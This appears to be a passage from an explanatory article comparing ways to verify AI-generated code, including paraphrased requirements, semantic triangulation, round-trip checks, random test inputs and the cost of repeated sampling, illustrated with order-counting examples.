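| Paraphrases, reject after any difference | 83.3% | 22.1% |

Paraphrasing the requirement detected four more faulty programs than repeating it unchanged, too small a difference to measure the advantage precisely. With the majority rule, the check passed 134 programs, of which 95.5% were correct, compared with 85.4% of all the programs. About 40% of the programs it rejected were correct.

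Faults went undetected mostly because the paraphrases were too similar. One task was to count the n-digit numbers that start or end with 1. Its paraphrases changed little more than "total quantity" to "total number", and all the programs made the same mistake.

Wang and Zhu attribute the false alarms to paraphrases that resemble one another but differ from the original. In their example, the meaning also changes. The requirement is to remove all numbers that occur more than once, which turns `[1, 2, 2, 3]` into `[1, 3]`. The paraphrase "eliminate any duplicate integers" could just as well mean keeping one copy of each, which gives `[1, 2, 3]`. The check therefore depends on accurate paraphrases.

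### Changing the problem

Dai and colleagues argue that rewording changes too little, because a model often repeats its mistake. On the task with question marks, GPT-4o wrote a correct program with probability 0.07, while its most common wrong behaviour had probability 0.23. Choosing the most common behaviour would therefore select a faulty program.

Their method, semantic triangulation, also has the model solve a different but related problem, such as finding the inputs that lead to a given output, and then tests whether the solutions are consistent with each other. Solving the inverse problem usually takes another algorithm, so the model is less likely to make a matching mistake. On competition tasks with GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, the method raised the probability of selecting a correct program by 16% compared with generated tests, paraphrases and formal specifications.

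It may help less when the model misreads a word. In the orders example, a related problem would be to find which totals cause an order to be counted. That problem would still contain the words "above 100 euros", and a model that misreads them once could misread them again.

### Runnable code, inputs and repeated samples

The five order-counting programs show where running code is better than comparing texts. The middle column applies if the description and the new program are accurate, and the last column applies if all the other sampled programs behave like A.

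| Program | Round trip from the code | Comparison with other samples |
|---|---|---|
| A, correct | passes | passes |
| B, missing feature | passes | fails if an input has a cancelled order above 100 euros |
| C, extra behaviour | passes | passes if only the returned numbers count |
| D, changed boundary | passes | fails if an input has a live order of exactly 100 euros |
| E, correct, written differently | passes | passes |

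Program E causes no difficulty because different wording or structure doesn't matter if the outputs are the same. Program C passes unless the comparison also records what each program writes to the log.

Comparing what programs do also requires running them. This is easy for a short Python function, but a script that deletes files has to run on an isolated machine, and a function from a large project needs the rest of the project. The programs must also accept inputs and return results in the same form, which is hard to arrange when each sample is a change to many files.

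Round trips can use a project's tests, but new code may have none, so a check needs another source of inputs. Random inputs can miss a boundary, such as an order of exactly 100 euros. Suppose each list has ten orders, half of all orders are cancelled, and the totals are random whole euros from 1 to 200. Then 1,000 lists will almost certainly include a live order of exactly 100 euros. If the totals are instead random amounts in cents up to 200 euros, the chance of including one is only about 22%.

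Repeated sampling multiplies the cost of writing the code. Valentin and colleagues paid $8.81 to generate ten GPT-4o programs for each of the 426 MBPP tasks, or about two cents per task, and $43.95 to generate fifty for each. That is cheap for short functions, but having a coding agent repeat several hours of work ten times would be expensive.
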